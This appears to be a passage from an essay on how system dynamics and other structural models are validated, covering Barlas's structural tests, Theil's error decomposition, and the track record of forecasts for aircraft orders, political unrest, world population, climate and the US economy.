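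A few of the model's curves have already turned, however, and Branderhorst's figures contain some evidence about them. She compared how each variable changed in the model and in the real world over the last five years of data. Food per person was already falling in all four scenarios, while in the data it was still rising. Death rates had started to rise slowly in the model but not in reality. Industrial output per person had also stalled in the standard run, where it was either falling or growing about a tenth as fast as in reality, depending on the data series she used.

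These are small movements over a short period, and the food data stopped in 2013. But they are the only comparisons in this body of work that test a turning point rather than the growth before it. In all of them, the real-world trend continued after the model's trend had begun to turn.

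## Tests designed for structural models

System dynamicists have long argued that other tests should come before comparing a model with past data, the test Turner and Branderhorst applied to World3. Barlas (1994) sets out the order they recommend in *Model validation in System Dynamics*. A modeller first checks each equation against what people know about the real system, then runs the model under unusual conditions to expose hidden flaws. The modeller compares the model with recorded patterns only if it passes both stages.

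The principle behind this order is "right behavior for the right reasons". A system dynamics model is a theory about causes, so Barlas holds that a critic can refute it by showing that one of its equations conflicts with a known cause, even if its output matches the data. Suppose a herd of goats grows by a fifth each year through breeding. A model in which a neighbour donates a larger number of goats each year could produce the same curve, but it would be useless for deciding how many females to keep.

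### Checking the equations

The direct checks need no simulation. The modeller compares each equation with what people who know the system report and with what researchers have found about similar systems. Each constant should stand for something real and have a plausible value. The units on both sides of each equation must agree without a scaling constant that means nothing outside the model. The modeller also tries extreme values in single equations. For example, if there are no goats, the equation for births must give zero.

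Such a check can expose a fault that statistical fitting conceals. Sterman (2002), in *All Models Are Wrong*, examined DICE, a model of climate and the economy that Nordhaus, the critic of World2, had published in 1992. With yearly data, its equation for the excess carbon dioxide in the air was

carbon this year = 0.64 × emissions + (1 − 1/120) × carbon last year

Nordhaus had estimated the 0.64 by regression. In the model, the other 36 percent of emissions vanishes, and so does the carbon that leaves the air later. In reality, this carbon goes into plants, soil and the ocean, which gradually fill up and return some of it. The equation therefore broke the law of conservation of matter, even though it was fitted to real data. This fault could be found without waiting to observe the climate of 2100. According to Sterman, correcting it increases the warming from a given amount of emissions,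 which weakens the model's case for low carbon taxes. Nordhaus's later model, RICE, does conserve carbon.

### Unusual conditions

Other faults appear only when the equations work together, so the next stage uses simulation. In an extreme-condition test, the modeller gives a parameter an absurd value and compares the result with what would obviously happen in reality. Benjamin Turner (not the Turner who compared World3 with data) gives examples from farming in *Model laboratories* (2020). Modelled plants should not grow without water, and with unlimited water they should still stop growing at their biological limit. A herd should stop growing if its feed supply is fixed.

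In a sensitivity test, the modeller finds the parameters that most affect the model's behaviour and asks whether the real system is just as sensitive to them. A modified-behaviour test requires a real case in which some part of the system was different. The modeller makes the same change in the model and compares its behaviour with that of the real case.

Barlas, in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* (1989), showed why a good fit is not enough. He invented an epidemic, treated it as the real world and built three faulty models of it. In this epidemic, people catch a disease, recover, stay immune for a while and then become susceptible again, so the number of visibly ill people rises and falls about every 32 months. Births add an upward trend.

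One of his models replaced births with a steady 23 immigrants a month. Another made immunity permanent, which removes the loop that causes the waves. Barlas then tuned that model's population growth until newborns supplied enough susceptible people to produce similar waves. The last model combined many small simplifications, such as leaving out delays.

| | Immigration model | Permanent-immunity model | Simplified model |
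|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to ordinary data | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Nobody recovers | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Sensitivity to parameters | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| One part of the system changed | Small error | Failed | Passed, roughly |

All three models passed the standard comparisons of period, amplitude and trend. The immigration model matched the invented world almost as well as a second run of that world with different random numbers did. But when Barlas set the recovery time to a million months, visible cases in the invented world rose sharply and then declined, because the visibly ill had no children, while the permanent-immunity model's waves continued as before. That model also reacted wrongly to halved fertility, which stretched its waves from 35 months to 60 but only slowed the upward trend in the invented world.

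Barlas knew the right answers because he had built the invented world himself. Someone modelling a real epidemic has to rely on what experts expect to happen if nobody recovers. Expert judgment works well where a physical limit determines the answer, but less well where the answer depends on how people react. For World3, everyone can agree that an economy with no resources produces nothing. The critics and the modellers disagree about what happens while resources are becoming scarce, which an extreme-condition test does not address.

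### Comparing patterns

Barlas recommends a six-step procedure for patterns that repeat. The modeller removes the long-run trend from both the simulated and the actual series, then compares their cycle lengths, their averages and the size of their swings. The modeller next checks whether one series leads the other in time, and finally calculates a single summary of the remaining difference.

To compare the length of the cycles, the modeller works out how strongly each series correlates with its own values one month earlier, two months earlier and so on. In a series with a 40-month cycle, the correlation peaks again at about 40 months. If the two sets of correlations differ by more than two standard errors at some lag, the model probably has the wrong period. For the averages and swings, Barlas uses simple percentage errors. The final summary is

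U = SD of (S − A) / (SD of S + SD of A)

where S is the simulated series, A is the actual one and SD is the standard deviation. U is 0 if the two series move together perfectly and 1 if each rises exactly when the other falls.

The last two steps are too strict for cycles sustained by random shocks. Two runs of the same model with different shocks, as in Forrester's experiment, have swings of equal size but eventually become uncorrelated. U is then √2/2, or about 0.71, which makes even a perfect model look poor. For such cycles, Sterman suggested in 1983 that modellers compare the average period, the amplitude and the relative timing of the variables, such as how long hiring lags behind orders.

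Barlas also advised against the usual tests of statistical significance. These tests assume that the data points are independent, but a stock stays close to its value a month earlier. The customary 5 percent threshold is unrelated to the model's purpose. The tests also start from the hypothesis that the model and the real system agree, so a model passes whenever the test finds no difference, and with few data almost any model will pass.

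If a model fails at the pattern stage, Barlas tells the modeller to adjust the parameters and not the structure, because the structure has already passed its own tests. A failure at this stage therefore doesn't count against the structure, which is reasonable only if the earlier tests were demanding.

The six steps do not apply to World3, whose standard run is a single boom and bust. Barlas thought it "practically impossible" to use standard statistical tools on such a one-time pattern. A modeller can only compare visible features of the modelled and real curves, such as the height of the peak or the number of times they change from bending upwards to bending downwards. World industry has not yet peaked, so its peak cannot yet be compared with the model's. By Barlas's rules, the case for or against World3 has to rest mainly on tests of its structure.

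### From 17 tests to 12

Forrester and his MIT colleague Peter Senge had published the field's best-known list of tests in 1980. It has 17 entries:

| Tests of | What the modeller checks |
|---|---|
| Structure (5) | Match with the known structure; parameter values; equations under extreme conditions; whether the model includes the important causes; units |
| Behaviour (8) | Reproducing past behaviour; predicting future behaviour; odd results when an assumption is removed; other systems of the same kind; surprising behaviour that turns out to be real; extreme policies; a wider model boundary; sensitivity to parameters |
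| Policy (4) | Whether the real system improves; whether the model correctly predicts the effect of a new policy; whether the advice survives a wider boundary; whether it survives other parameter values |

Forrester once included predicting future behaviour among the tests for building confidence in a model. This test covered patterns, shifts from one pattern to another, and even events. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* (2006), compared his list with the 12 tests in Sterman's 2000 textbook. They found that the lists largely overlapped, but Sterman had added a test for errors in the numerical method and dropped behaviour prediction. He had already left it out of his 1983 version of the list, where "behavior prediction" means only predicting the results of a new policy.

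Forrester's argument that noise makes cycles unpredictable could justify dropping tests of whether a model predicts events, but not tests of whether it predicts patterns, which system dynamicists say they can do. Sterman's 2000 list still includes the related question of whether the model has correctly anticipated how the system responds to new conditions.

Testing a model on other systems of the same kind is a partial substitute for waiting. A model of cities, for example, should reproduce both New York and Calcutta when the modeller enters each city's parameters. There is only one world, but someone could test World3's account of depletion on one resource in one region. Sterman described such a case in 2002. Oil production in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii had grown for about a century, peaked in 1970 and then fallen by more than half, despite better technology and periods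 of record prices and drilling. He called the shift towards depletion "inevitable". The depletion mechanism would have seemed to pass the test then, but fracking later raised production, which by 2018 exceeded the 1970 peak. Critics who expected prices and technology to counteract depletion can cite this recovery as evidence.

Few modellers work through the whole list. Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005), in *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, applied all 12 of Sterman's tests to a published model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury. This took them about 95 hours, including 37 on sensitivity analysis, which gave them few insights and led to no changes in the model. One hour of checking units revealed missing conversion factors and several meaningless scaling constants in the published model. In another two hours, they learned that the model needed many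 changes before it could represent larger or smaller patients. They rated the benefits themselves, and on a single model, so their ranking of the tests is tentative.

### Splitting the error

Sterman regarded historical fit as a weak test, but a necessary one. In 1983 he criticised his colleagues for merely plotting the simulated and actual curves together and asking readers whether they looked close enough. He recommended a formula from the econometrician Henri Theil that separates different sources of error. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (S − A)², and it always equals the sum of three terms:

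MSE = (mean of S − mean of A)² + (SD of S − SD of A)² + 2 × (1 − r) × SD of S × SD of A

Here r is the correlation between the two series. The first term is bias, which is large if the model is too high or too low on average. The second is unequal variation, which is large if the model's trend or swings are too steep or too shallow. The third is unequal covariation, which is large if the two series do not rise and fall together from point to point. Dividing each term by the MSE gives its share of the error.

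Suppose a model estimates a herd at 100, 120, 140 and 160 goats in four successive years, and the owner counts 110, 110, 130 and 170. The model is off by 10 goats every year, so the MSE is 100. Both series average 130, so there is no bias. Unequal variation accounts for 5 percent of the squared error and unequal covariation for 95 percent. The model has the right trend but lacks the fluctuation around it. If each estimate were 10 goats higher, the MSE would be 200 and half of it would be bias.

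Sterman applied the formula to his own model of energy and the US economy, which runs from 1950 to 2050. He had built it to study how depletion and rising energy prices affect long-run growth, and had explicitly excluded the business cycle. These are the four variables with the largest errors:

| Variable | Typical error | Share from bias | From unequal variation | From unequal covariation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
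| Energy price | 14.0% | 58% | About 0% | About 42% |
| Share of energy imported | 13.9% | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Private investment | 11.7% | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Net energy consumption | 9.7% | 16% | 62% | 22% |

The typical error is the root mean square of the percentage errors, whereas the shares divide up the squared error in the variable's own units. Multiplying investment's 2 percent bias share by its 11.7 percent typical error therefore doesn't give the amount by which bias makes investment too high or too low.

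Investment resembles the herd in the example. The model followed the trend closely, while actual investment rose and fell around it with the business cycle. Imports showed the same pattern. The model also reproduced their rapid rise after 1970, helped by the actual OPEC oil prices that Sterman supplied for each year up to 1982.

The error in net energy consumption came from the model's simplifying assumption that 80 percent of primary energy reached users. The real figure fell from 88 percent in 1950 to 70 percent in 1977. Even if everything else were correct, this assumption would make consumption 9 percent too low in 1950 and 14 percent too high in 1977. The simulated line therefore rises too steeply, and this appears in the formula as unequal variation.

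Unequal covariation can be a serious error in a model of overshoot, though Sterman treated it as mostly harmless because it usually comes from noise or from cycles that the modeller left out on purpose. Suppose a simulated herd goes 100, 200, 300, 200, 100, 100, 100 over seven years, and the real herd goes 100, 100, 100, 200, 300, 200, 100. The real peak comes two years after the simulated one, and the typical error is 120 goats in a herd that averages 157. Both series have the same mean and the same standard deviation, so all of the error is unequal covariation, and the formula alone cannot distinguish the wrong date from random noise. Sterman warned that a shift in time can produce this result, and that nothing replaces plotting the two series.

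### Errors outside the purpose

Sterman could dismiss the error in investment because system dynamicists judge a model by its purpose. Forrester wrote that validity "divorced from purpose, has no useful meaning". Barlas likewise describes models as more or less useful rather than true or false. This is sensible up to a point. A model that ignores the kids born each spring can help an owner decide how many goats to keep over the next 20 years, but not how much hay to order for February.

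A modeller can excuse any failure by saying afterwards that the model was never meant to get that variable right. Zagonel and Corbet observe that modellers often explain discrepancies away by citing seasonal or random influences they had left out, or variables they had supplied from outside the model.

Modellers can answer this objection by declaring the model's purpose and the patterns it excludes before they see the errors. Sterman's model meets this condition for investment, since it left out the business cycle by design. His explanation can also be checked, because errors caused by the business cycle should follow booms and recessions and roughly cancel out over several cycles. Bias made up only 2 percent of the squared error, which fits that explanation, while a steady drift away from the data would not have.

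The excuse is much weaker for the energy price. The real price fell by more than 30 percent between 1950 and 1970, then rose by 130 percent in seven years, and the model missed part of the long decline. Sterman replied that he could easily have tuned the model to match, but that this would only have hidden how much of the behaviour it could generate by itself. That is a good reason not to tune a model, but the model still got a variable central to its stated purpose wrong. To explain the decline, he lists larger power plants, unusually fast technical progress in the energy sector and the discovery of cheaper resources. Nordhaus and the Sussex group had accused the world models of neglecting just this kind of progress.

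Events caused by something a model leaves out must be excluded from its successes as well as its failures. World3 leaves out wars and epidemics, so a slump caused by either should not count for or against the model, even if it comes in the predicted decade.

### The quarrel with econometricians

Econometricians, who estimate economic relationships statistically from data, were among the most persistent critics of system dynamics. Sommer reviewed the dispute in *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models* (1981). Both sides accepted that a model might be valid for one use, such as predicting how a tax affects employment, and not for another, but they disagreed about what models in general are for. Econometricians wanted accurate predictions of future values, while system dynamicists wanted to improve how a system behaves and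 thought getting its general pattern right was enough for that.

For Forrester, the final test of a model was whether the real system improved when people adopted policies based on it. Sommer pointed out that this test comes too late to guide the choice of policies, and that how much of any improvement the policies caused is very hard to tell.

His most serious charge was that the tests of structure are circular. Forrester told modellers to judge a model's structure by the knowledge of people familiar with the system, but modellers had already used that knowledge to build the model, so checking against it again adds no support. That would leave only the comparison of the model's behaviour with the system's, and Forrester himself admitted that an endless variety of wrong models could match a given curve.

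Barlas's simulation tests answer part of Sommer's charge. Even a modeller who takes every equation from experts may not foresee what the equations produce together when nobody recovers from the disease, so the result may contradict what those experts expect. A modified-behaviour test can also bring in a real case that the modeller did not use. The charge is strongest against direct checks that the builder carries out alone, and much weaker when an outsider does the checking, as Sterman did with Nordhaus's carbon equation.

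The two sides also argued about statistical estimates of parameters. Senge generated artificial data from one of Forrester's models, added 10 percent measurement error and tried to recover the parameters by regression. Nearly all the estimates were statistically significant, but many were badly wrong. One parameter with a true value of −1 was estimated at about −0.1. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, argued that modellers should choose variables by their effect on the whole model's behaviour rather than by significance tests on single equations.

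Sommer replied that Senge had used methods unsuited to data with measurement errors, and that another researcher had obtained excellent estimates from the same model with a better method. He also ran the model with Senge's wrong estimates and found that its general behaviour was unchanged. Sommer offered this as a defence of statistical methods, but it is also a problem for pattern tests, because a match with the pattern cannot show that the parameters are right if badly wrong ones produce the same pattern.

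### Automated pattern tests

*Structure-oriented Behavior Tests in Model Validation* (Barlas and Kanar, 2000) describes a program that has modellers choose the pattern they expect, such as S-shaped growth or oscillation, from a list before they see a result. The modeller then runs the model under a chosen condition. The program classifies the output with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for recognising sequences, and reports whether it matches the expected pattern.

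The lecture slides *Credibility, validity and testing of Dynamic Simulation Models* (2016), also by Barlas, present a later package that scores each run against 25 classes of pattern. It can also map which combinations of parameter values produce a given pattern. Such a map would show how far a disputed assumption can be changed before the pattern itself changes, and not only its timing.

The PySD Cookbook, a guide to running system dynamics models in Python, turns modellers' written claims into tests. One political model came with the written claim that a state facing protest may "swing back and forth" between concessions and repression. The corresponding test checks whether the balance between concessions and threats reverses at some point during a run. A similar test for "collapse" in World3 could require industrial output to fall by at least a third within 20 years of its peak. Readers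 would then at least agree on which runs, and which real histories, count as a collapse.

Barlas's software can also search for parameter values that produce a pattern the user has chosen, which is useful for calibration and policy design. But once a modeller has tuned a model to show a pattern, that pattern in the output is no longer evidence for the model's structure. Barlas's permanent-immunity model, for example, had convincing waves because it had been tuned to produce them.

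## Structural models used to forecast

Most tests of a model's structure do not require dated forecasts, and many system dynamicists refuse to make them. Some structural modellers have made them anyway, for aircraft orders, political unrest, world population and global temperature. Their record is mixed, and the forecasts often succeeded or failed for reasons outside the model.

### Aircraft orders

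From 1987 to 1994, Lyneis and his colleagues at the consultancy Pugh-Roberts modelled the world market for commercial jets, first for an aircraft manufacturer and later for a parts supplier. Orders had long come in waves, and the manufacturer wanted to know whether the current wave was about to peak, whether to add factory capacity and when to launch its next aircraft.

In the model, people fly more when the economy grows. Airlines can then spread their fixed costs over more passengers, so they cut fares and attract still more passengers. They also order aircraft. As manufacturers' order books fill up, the wait for delivery grows, say from two years to three, so airlines order even further ahead. Some place duplicate orders with rival manufacturers, intending to cancel or delay one. This loop takes three to five years, by which time the economy has often turned down. The airlines then have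 to raise fares to pay for aircraft they don't need, and orders collapse.

The first runs of the model showed orders already at their peak, but the manufacturer's order book was still growing. The manufacturer's sales and marketing staff helped explain why. Leasing companies, which had previously only financed aircraft that airlines ordered, had begun to order fleets of their own to rent out. The team added these companies to the model, using the manufacturer's best guesses about the market share the leasing companies wanted and how quickly airlines would allow for the leased aircraft in their own orders. The revised model correctly forecast the peak of 1989 and the downturn after it. By then, the manufacturer had dropped its plans for a large expansion.

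This was a genuine forecast, because the team made its initial projections in 1987 and 1988. The client could also confirm the leasing companies' role in the market, so they were not just a way to change the projected curve. But the first version put the peak too early, and the team could correct it only because new orders arrived within months. Someone forecasting several decades ahead may have to wait much longer for such evidence.

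Lyneis tested which assumptions the forecast depended on. Changing the paths of economic growth and fuel prices made little difference. If he removed the leasing companies or kept the delivery delay at its 1987 value, the model missed the timing and size of the peak and trough, so the forecast came from the model's structure. The client also tried high and low guesses for the leasing companies' targets. These changed the number of orders, but in either case airlines in the model ordered far too many aircraft in 1989 and 1990, which was enough to decide against new factories.

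The peak was only a year or two away, and such peaks come roughly a decade apart, so forecasting it was compatible even with Forrester's noise argument. Lyneis acknowledges that not all forecasts turn out as accurate. He was a consultant describing a success, and one success does not show how often such models get the date right.

The leasing companies illustrate a wider problem. *Time-Related Sources of Model Failure*, by the planning consultant Jay Forrest, lists the emergence of new loops among the common reasons models fail over longer horizons. New loops often form where an industry leaves a demand unmet. The Stanley brothers, for example, kept the price of their steam cars high, which left room for Henry Ford's cheap petrol car. A model of the steam-car market could have fit past sales well without including petrol cars. Forrest also warns that a slow loop that hardly matters over one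 year can dominate over several decades. World3's runs extend 130 years beyond 1970, which is ample time for both problems to develop.

### Fit or forecast?

Lyneis also describes a model of the North American helicopter market, built much like the aircraft model. For comparison, his colleagues fitted a regression that estimated helicopter sales from the previous year's economic growth and change in oil prices. The regression had an R² of 0.4, meaning it accounted for 40 percent of the variance in sales, while the simulation had an R² of 0.84. The regression also badly underestimated the peak and the slump.

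These numbers measure historical fit. The chart covers 1976 to 1986, and Lyneis does not mention holding any years back from calibration. The regression has only two inputs, while a simulation of this kind has many more adjustable parameters. Extra parameters raise R² whether or not they mean anything. With eleven yearly sales figures, a regression with ten inputs and a constant would normally reach an R² of 1 even if the inputs were random numbers.

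The simulation may still have been the better forecasting tool, since the similar aircraft model did well. The team could have tested this by calibrating both models on the years up to 1983 and comparing their forecasts for the next three years.

### Unrest around 2020

In 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had turned to history, wrote a letter to *Nature* forecasting growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Mauldin Economics' *This Was All Predicted 10 Years Ago* reprints part of the letter. Turchin noted that American unrest had spiked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another spike could be due around 2020. He also cited a long economic cycle and a coming rise in the number of people in their twenties, and wrote that all these cycles "look set to peak in the years around 2020".

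Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the result. They compare revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and a trigger that nobody can predict releases it. Their model estimates only the pressure:

political stress = popular pressure × elite competition × weakness of the state

Popular pressure rises when wages fall behind output per person, when more people live in cities and when people in their twenties make up more of the population. Elite competition rises when more elites seek a limited amount of income and a limited number of government posts. The model measures state weakness by multiplying government debt as a share of GDP by the share of people who distrust the government. Because the model multiplies the three factors together, a 25 percent rise in each nearly doubles the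 result. The result is an index, not a count of riots, so it indicates whether unrest is likely to grow but not by how much or on what day.

Turchin and Korotayev then counted riots and anti-government demonstrations involving about 100 people or more. After 2010 both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States, and Britain followed the same pattern. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the prediction had been accurate.

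Turchin's forecast deserves some credit. Unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so anyone who extended the trend would have forecast more calm. Turchin also named a place and a decade, and could have been wrong about either.

The evidence for a peak is much weaker, because the data stopped in 2018. The retrospective says the forecast "did not focus on any specific year", which fits poorly with the letter's peak around 2020. It also omits the 50-year cycle, which the letter relied on, from the model. If unrest peaked around 2020, it should have declined since. But Turchin and Korotayev expected that turbulence might continue for years, because such periods typically last 10 to 15 years. A later magazine profile of Turchin is titled *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning*. He was right that unrest would rise, but the peak is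 still unconfirmed.

Some of the increase in the count may also reflect changes in reporting, because the database draws on newspaper archives. Turchin and Korotayev compared the database with a second one and found similar broad trends, but that comparison ends in 2010, just as the forecast period begins.

The rise also doesn't show that their explanation is right. They had full models only for the United States and Britain, yet unrest grew at the same time in three countries for which they had no full model. Perhaps the same pressures had built up there. A shared shock, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the spending cuts that followed, would also explain the rise, and the index leaves out influences from abroad. Turchin and Korotayev accept that countries so closely connected are not independent cases.

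Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed the theory's research field in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*. They found 35 works mainly about the theory, of which 16 applied it to particular cases and only two set out to test it. One was Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of Turchin's own forecast. They argue that a single forecast, however accurate, cannot validate a research programme. A set of such forecasts, scored together, would be more informative.

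### Randers's forecast for 2052

In 2012 Jørgen Randers, one of the World3 team, published *2052*, a book he presented as a forecast. World3's scenarios had left policy choices open, but here Randers gave his own judgment of what people would do. He expected governments to respond slowly to environmental problems, and birth rates to fall quickly as people moved to cities. He forecast that world population would peak at about 8.1 billion in the early 2040s.

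World population passed 8.1 billion by early 2024, almost two decades before the peak Randers expected. His figure for the peak is therefore already too low, though his date could still be right. If growth, now about 70 million a year, fell steadily to zero by 2042, population would peak at about 8.8 billion, well below the UN's forecast of 10.3 billion for the 2080s.

Randers's forecast required population growth to start slowing almost immediately. In 2012 the world had about 7.1 billion people and was adding more than 80 million a year. Even if that annual increase had started to shrink at once and fallen steadily to zero over 30 years, the population would still have grown by 1.2 billion, and Randers allowed for only 1 billion. Instead, growth stayed above 80 million a year for most of the 2010s.

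Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020) also disagree with the UN. Their paper, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, forecasts that world population will peak at about 9.7 billion in 2064. In all three forecasts, growth slows and then turns into decline, but the peaks are up to four decades apart.

The miss is not strong evidence against World3, because Randers worked mainly with spreadsheets and his own judgment about birth rates. But it is easier to interpret than a miss by one of World3's scenarios, because his forecast was not conditional on any particular policy.

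### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

A climate projection can be wrong because of the model's physics or because of the emissions it assumes. The physics determines how much warming the model projects for a given increase in greenhouse gases. Emissions depend on economies and governments, and climate modellers don't claim to be able to predict them.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) assessed the two separately. It compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with measured temperatures from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. A projection counted as consistent with the data if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

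They then corrected for the inputs. Greenhouse gases and other influences change how much energy the earth gains or loses. Scientists call this change "forcing" and measure it in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming in each projection by the increase in forcing that the modellers had assumed. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

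warming per doubling = 3.7 × warming / increase in forcing

They made the same calculation for the real world, using measured temperatures and estimates of the actual forcing, and compared the two results. An invented example shows how this works.

| | Increase in forcing | Warming | Warming per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 1.0 | 0.6°C | 2.2°C |
| Model A | 1.5 | 0.9°C | 2.2°C |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.6°C | 3.0°C |

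Model A's physics is right, but it forecasts 50 percent too much warming because the forcing assumed in it was too high. Model B forecasts the temperature exactly, but only because two errors cancel out. Someone who looked only at temperatures would wrongly choose Model B over Model A.

After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, up from 10. Five more had become consistent, and one no longer was.

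Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a projection no better than assuming no warming. The table shows the scores for six projections. Murray Mitchell published one in 1970, and Nordhaus, the critic of World2, published another in 1977. James Hansen's team at NASA published three in 1988, for scenarios with high (A), medium (B) and low (C) emissions. The sixth is from the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in 1990.

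| Projection | Score for temperature | Score after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Hansen A, 1988 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen B, 1988 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen C, 1988 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Hansen's team had called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible of the three, but it projected about 54 percent too much warming. Its forcing grew 27 percent too fast, mainly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. These wrong inputs explain a little over half of the excess warming. The rest arose because the model warmed about 21 percent too much for a given amount of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). That remaining error is within the uncertainty of the data, so the projection passed.

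Mitchell's projection is like Model B. The correction reveals two errors in several models of the 1970s. They assumed that the air warms at once, without the delay from heating the oceans, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low.

Hausfather and colleagues compared ratios of warming to forcing instead of rerunning the old models with the actual inputs. This method works only if warming is roughly proportional to forcing. In Scenario C, forcing stops growing after 2000, but temperatures continue to rise because the oceans are still warming in response to earlier forcing, so the ratio comes out too high. This explains how the same model could pass with Scenarios A and B and fail with C.

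The estimates of actual forcing are also uncertain, and a wide margin of error makes the test easier to pass. The average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the rise from 10 to 14 overstates the improvement. Using no warming as the baseline was fair in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. By the 1990s, extending the recent warming trend would have been a harder forecast to beat.

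Even so, the result is much stronger evidence than World3's fit to data from 1970 to 2000. Greenhouse gases were already warming the planet during the test period, so the mechanism that matters for the rest of this century was active, unlike the mechanism behind the collapse that World3 projects.

### Newer data and newer models

RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a web page by climate scientists, updated the comparison with Hansen's scenarios in January 2026. Since 1984 the world has warmed by 0.23°C per decade, compared with 0.35°C in Scenario A, 0.29°C in B and 0.15°C in C. Scenario B's warming rate is now about 26 percent too high, down from 54 percent in the earlier comparison. The two figures cover different periods and neither is corrected for forcing, so the change doesn't mean that the model's physics was better than it had seemed.

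Newer models have not matched the record better. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the generation of models run around 2020 shows, on average, about 25 percent faster warming since 1970 than was observed, because some are unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide. Errors in assumed emissions cannot explain much of this excess, since these models used recorded greenhouse gas levels up to 2014.

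Natural variation, such as changes in ocean currents, is another possible explanation besides wrong inputs and wrong physics. It can warm or cool the surface for decades, and correcting the inputs does not remove its effect. The news report *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official* (Aris, 2026) describes research suggesting that such variation held down measured warming between 1981 and 2014. If so, scientists may have been wrong to give the hottest models less weight. Other estimates that use temperatures up to 2024 still favour the low to middle part of the models' range, so the question is open.

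### A simulated economy after 2019

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) simulated the US economy using machine learning and economic theory. They trained a neural network on survey data to imitate how households change their spending and working hours. Standard economic equations then turned those choices into wages, output and debt. Mi and colleagues started the simulation in 2014, tested 512 sets of parameters against data for 2015 to 2019, and used the best-fitting set, unchanged, for 2020 to 2025.

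| Years | Error before calibration | Error after calibration | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, runs used to choose the parameters | 1.87 | 1.03 | 45.1% |
| 2015–2019, new runs | 1.96 | 1.31 | 33.0% |
| 2020–2025, new runs | 4.45 | 3.70 | 16.8% |

The simulation includes chance, so two runs with the same parameters differ. The drop from 45.1 to 33.0 percent suggests that some of the apparent improvement came from fitting the particular runs used in the search. The further drop to 16.8 percent is partly due to calculating the percentage from a larger error. If the error has the same scale in both periods, calibration reduced it by 0.75 in the later years, slightly more than the 0.65 in new runs of the earlier years, but the remaining error was nearly three times as large.

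The main reason was the pandemic. The simulation missed the fall in output in 2020, and so did the older economic model that Mi and colleagues used for comparison. They could not have predicted the pandemic with any choice of parameters based on 2015 to 2019.

They then supplied the missing shock, a step similar to the climate correction. They cut working hours in 2020 to 92 percent of what households had planned and left everything else unchanged. In the model, output fell by 3.3 percent and consumption by 4.4 percent, both in the right direction. When the cut ended in 2021, output grew by 5.2 percent, compared with 6.1 percent in reality, and consumption by only 3.1 percent, compared with 8.5 percent.

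This is weaker evidence than the climate result, because the 92 percent was hypothetical. Mi and colleagues tried cuts to 96, 92 and 88 percent and described all three that way. In almost any economic model, output falls if people work less and recovers when they return to work. The size of the rebound in consumption is a more demanding test, and the simulation did badly on it.

When the simulation was restarted each year from the latest data, its forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 percent of actual output, consumption and capital. For output, that is better than a forecast of no change since 2023, which would have been off by a little under 3 percent.

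Mi and colleagues also give a reason such models can fail without an outside shock. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under the next. Publishing a forecast can also change behaviour in this way.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Lyneis points out that people base their decisions partly on forecasts. In 1980 and 1981, oil companies invested $500 billion because they expected prices to rise by 50 percent by 1985. Forecasters had told them that demand would grow from 52 million barrels a day to 60 million. Instead, demand fell to 46 million, and prices collapsed. The demand forecast would have been wrong even without the new wells, but the wells that companies drilled because of it added to the glut and pushed prices down further.

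The oil forecasters did not intend this, but people who forecast disasters usually hope to be proved wrong. In a 2010 letter quoted by Futurism, Turchin wrote that "societies can avert disaster" and recommended more progressive taxes. If unrest had then stayed low, he could have credited his warning, or his critics could have called the forecast a failure. Deciding between them would have required checking whether the causes in his model had changed. Complexity Science Hub's *Media Attention for Peter Turchin’s Predictions* quotes him as saying in 2013 that the first step was to reverse the growth of inequality, and adds that this obviously did not happen. The warning had therefore not removed the conditions behind the forecast, so it was fair to test the forecast against what happened.

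In 2026, climate scientists replaced the emissions scenarios used in their models. According to bne IntelliNews, the new high scenario assumes 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2024 and 2100, about half the total in the highest previous scenario. The reasons given were cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* credits climate action for the change. Shellenberger (2026), a critic of climate activism, argues instead that the evidence had refuted the high-emissions scenario long before, and that some scientists kept calling it possible.

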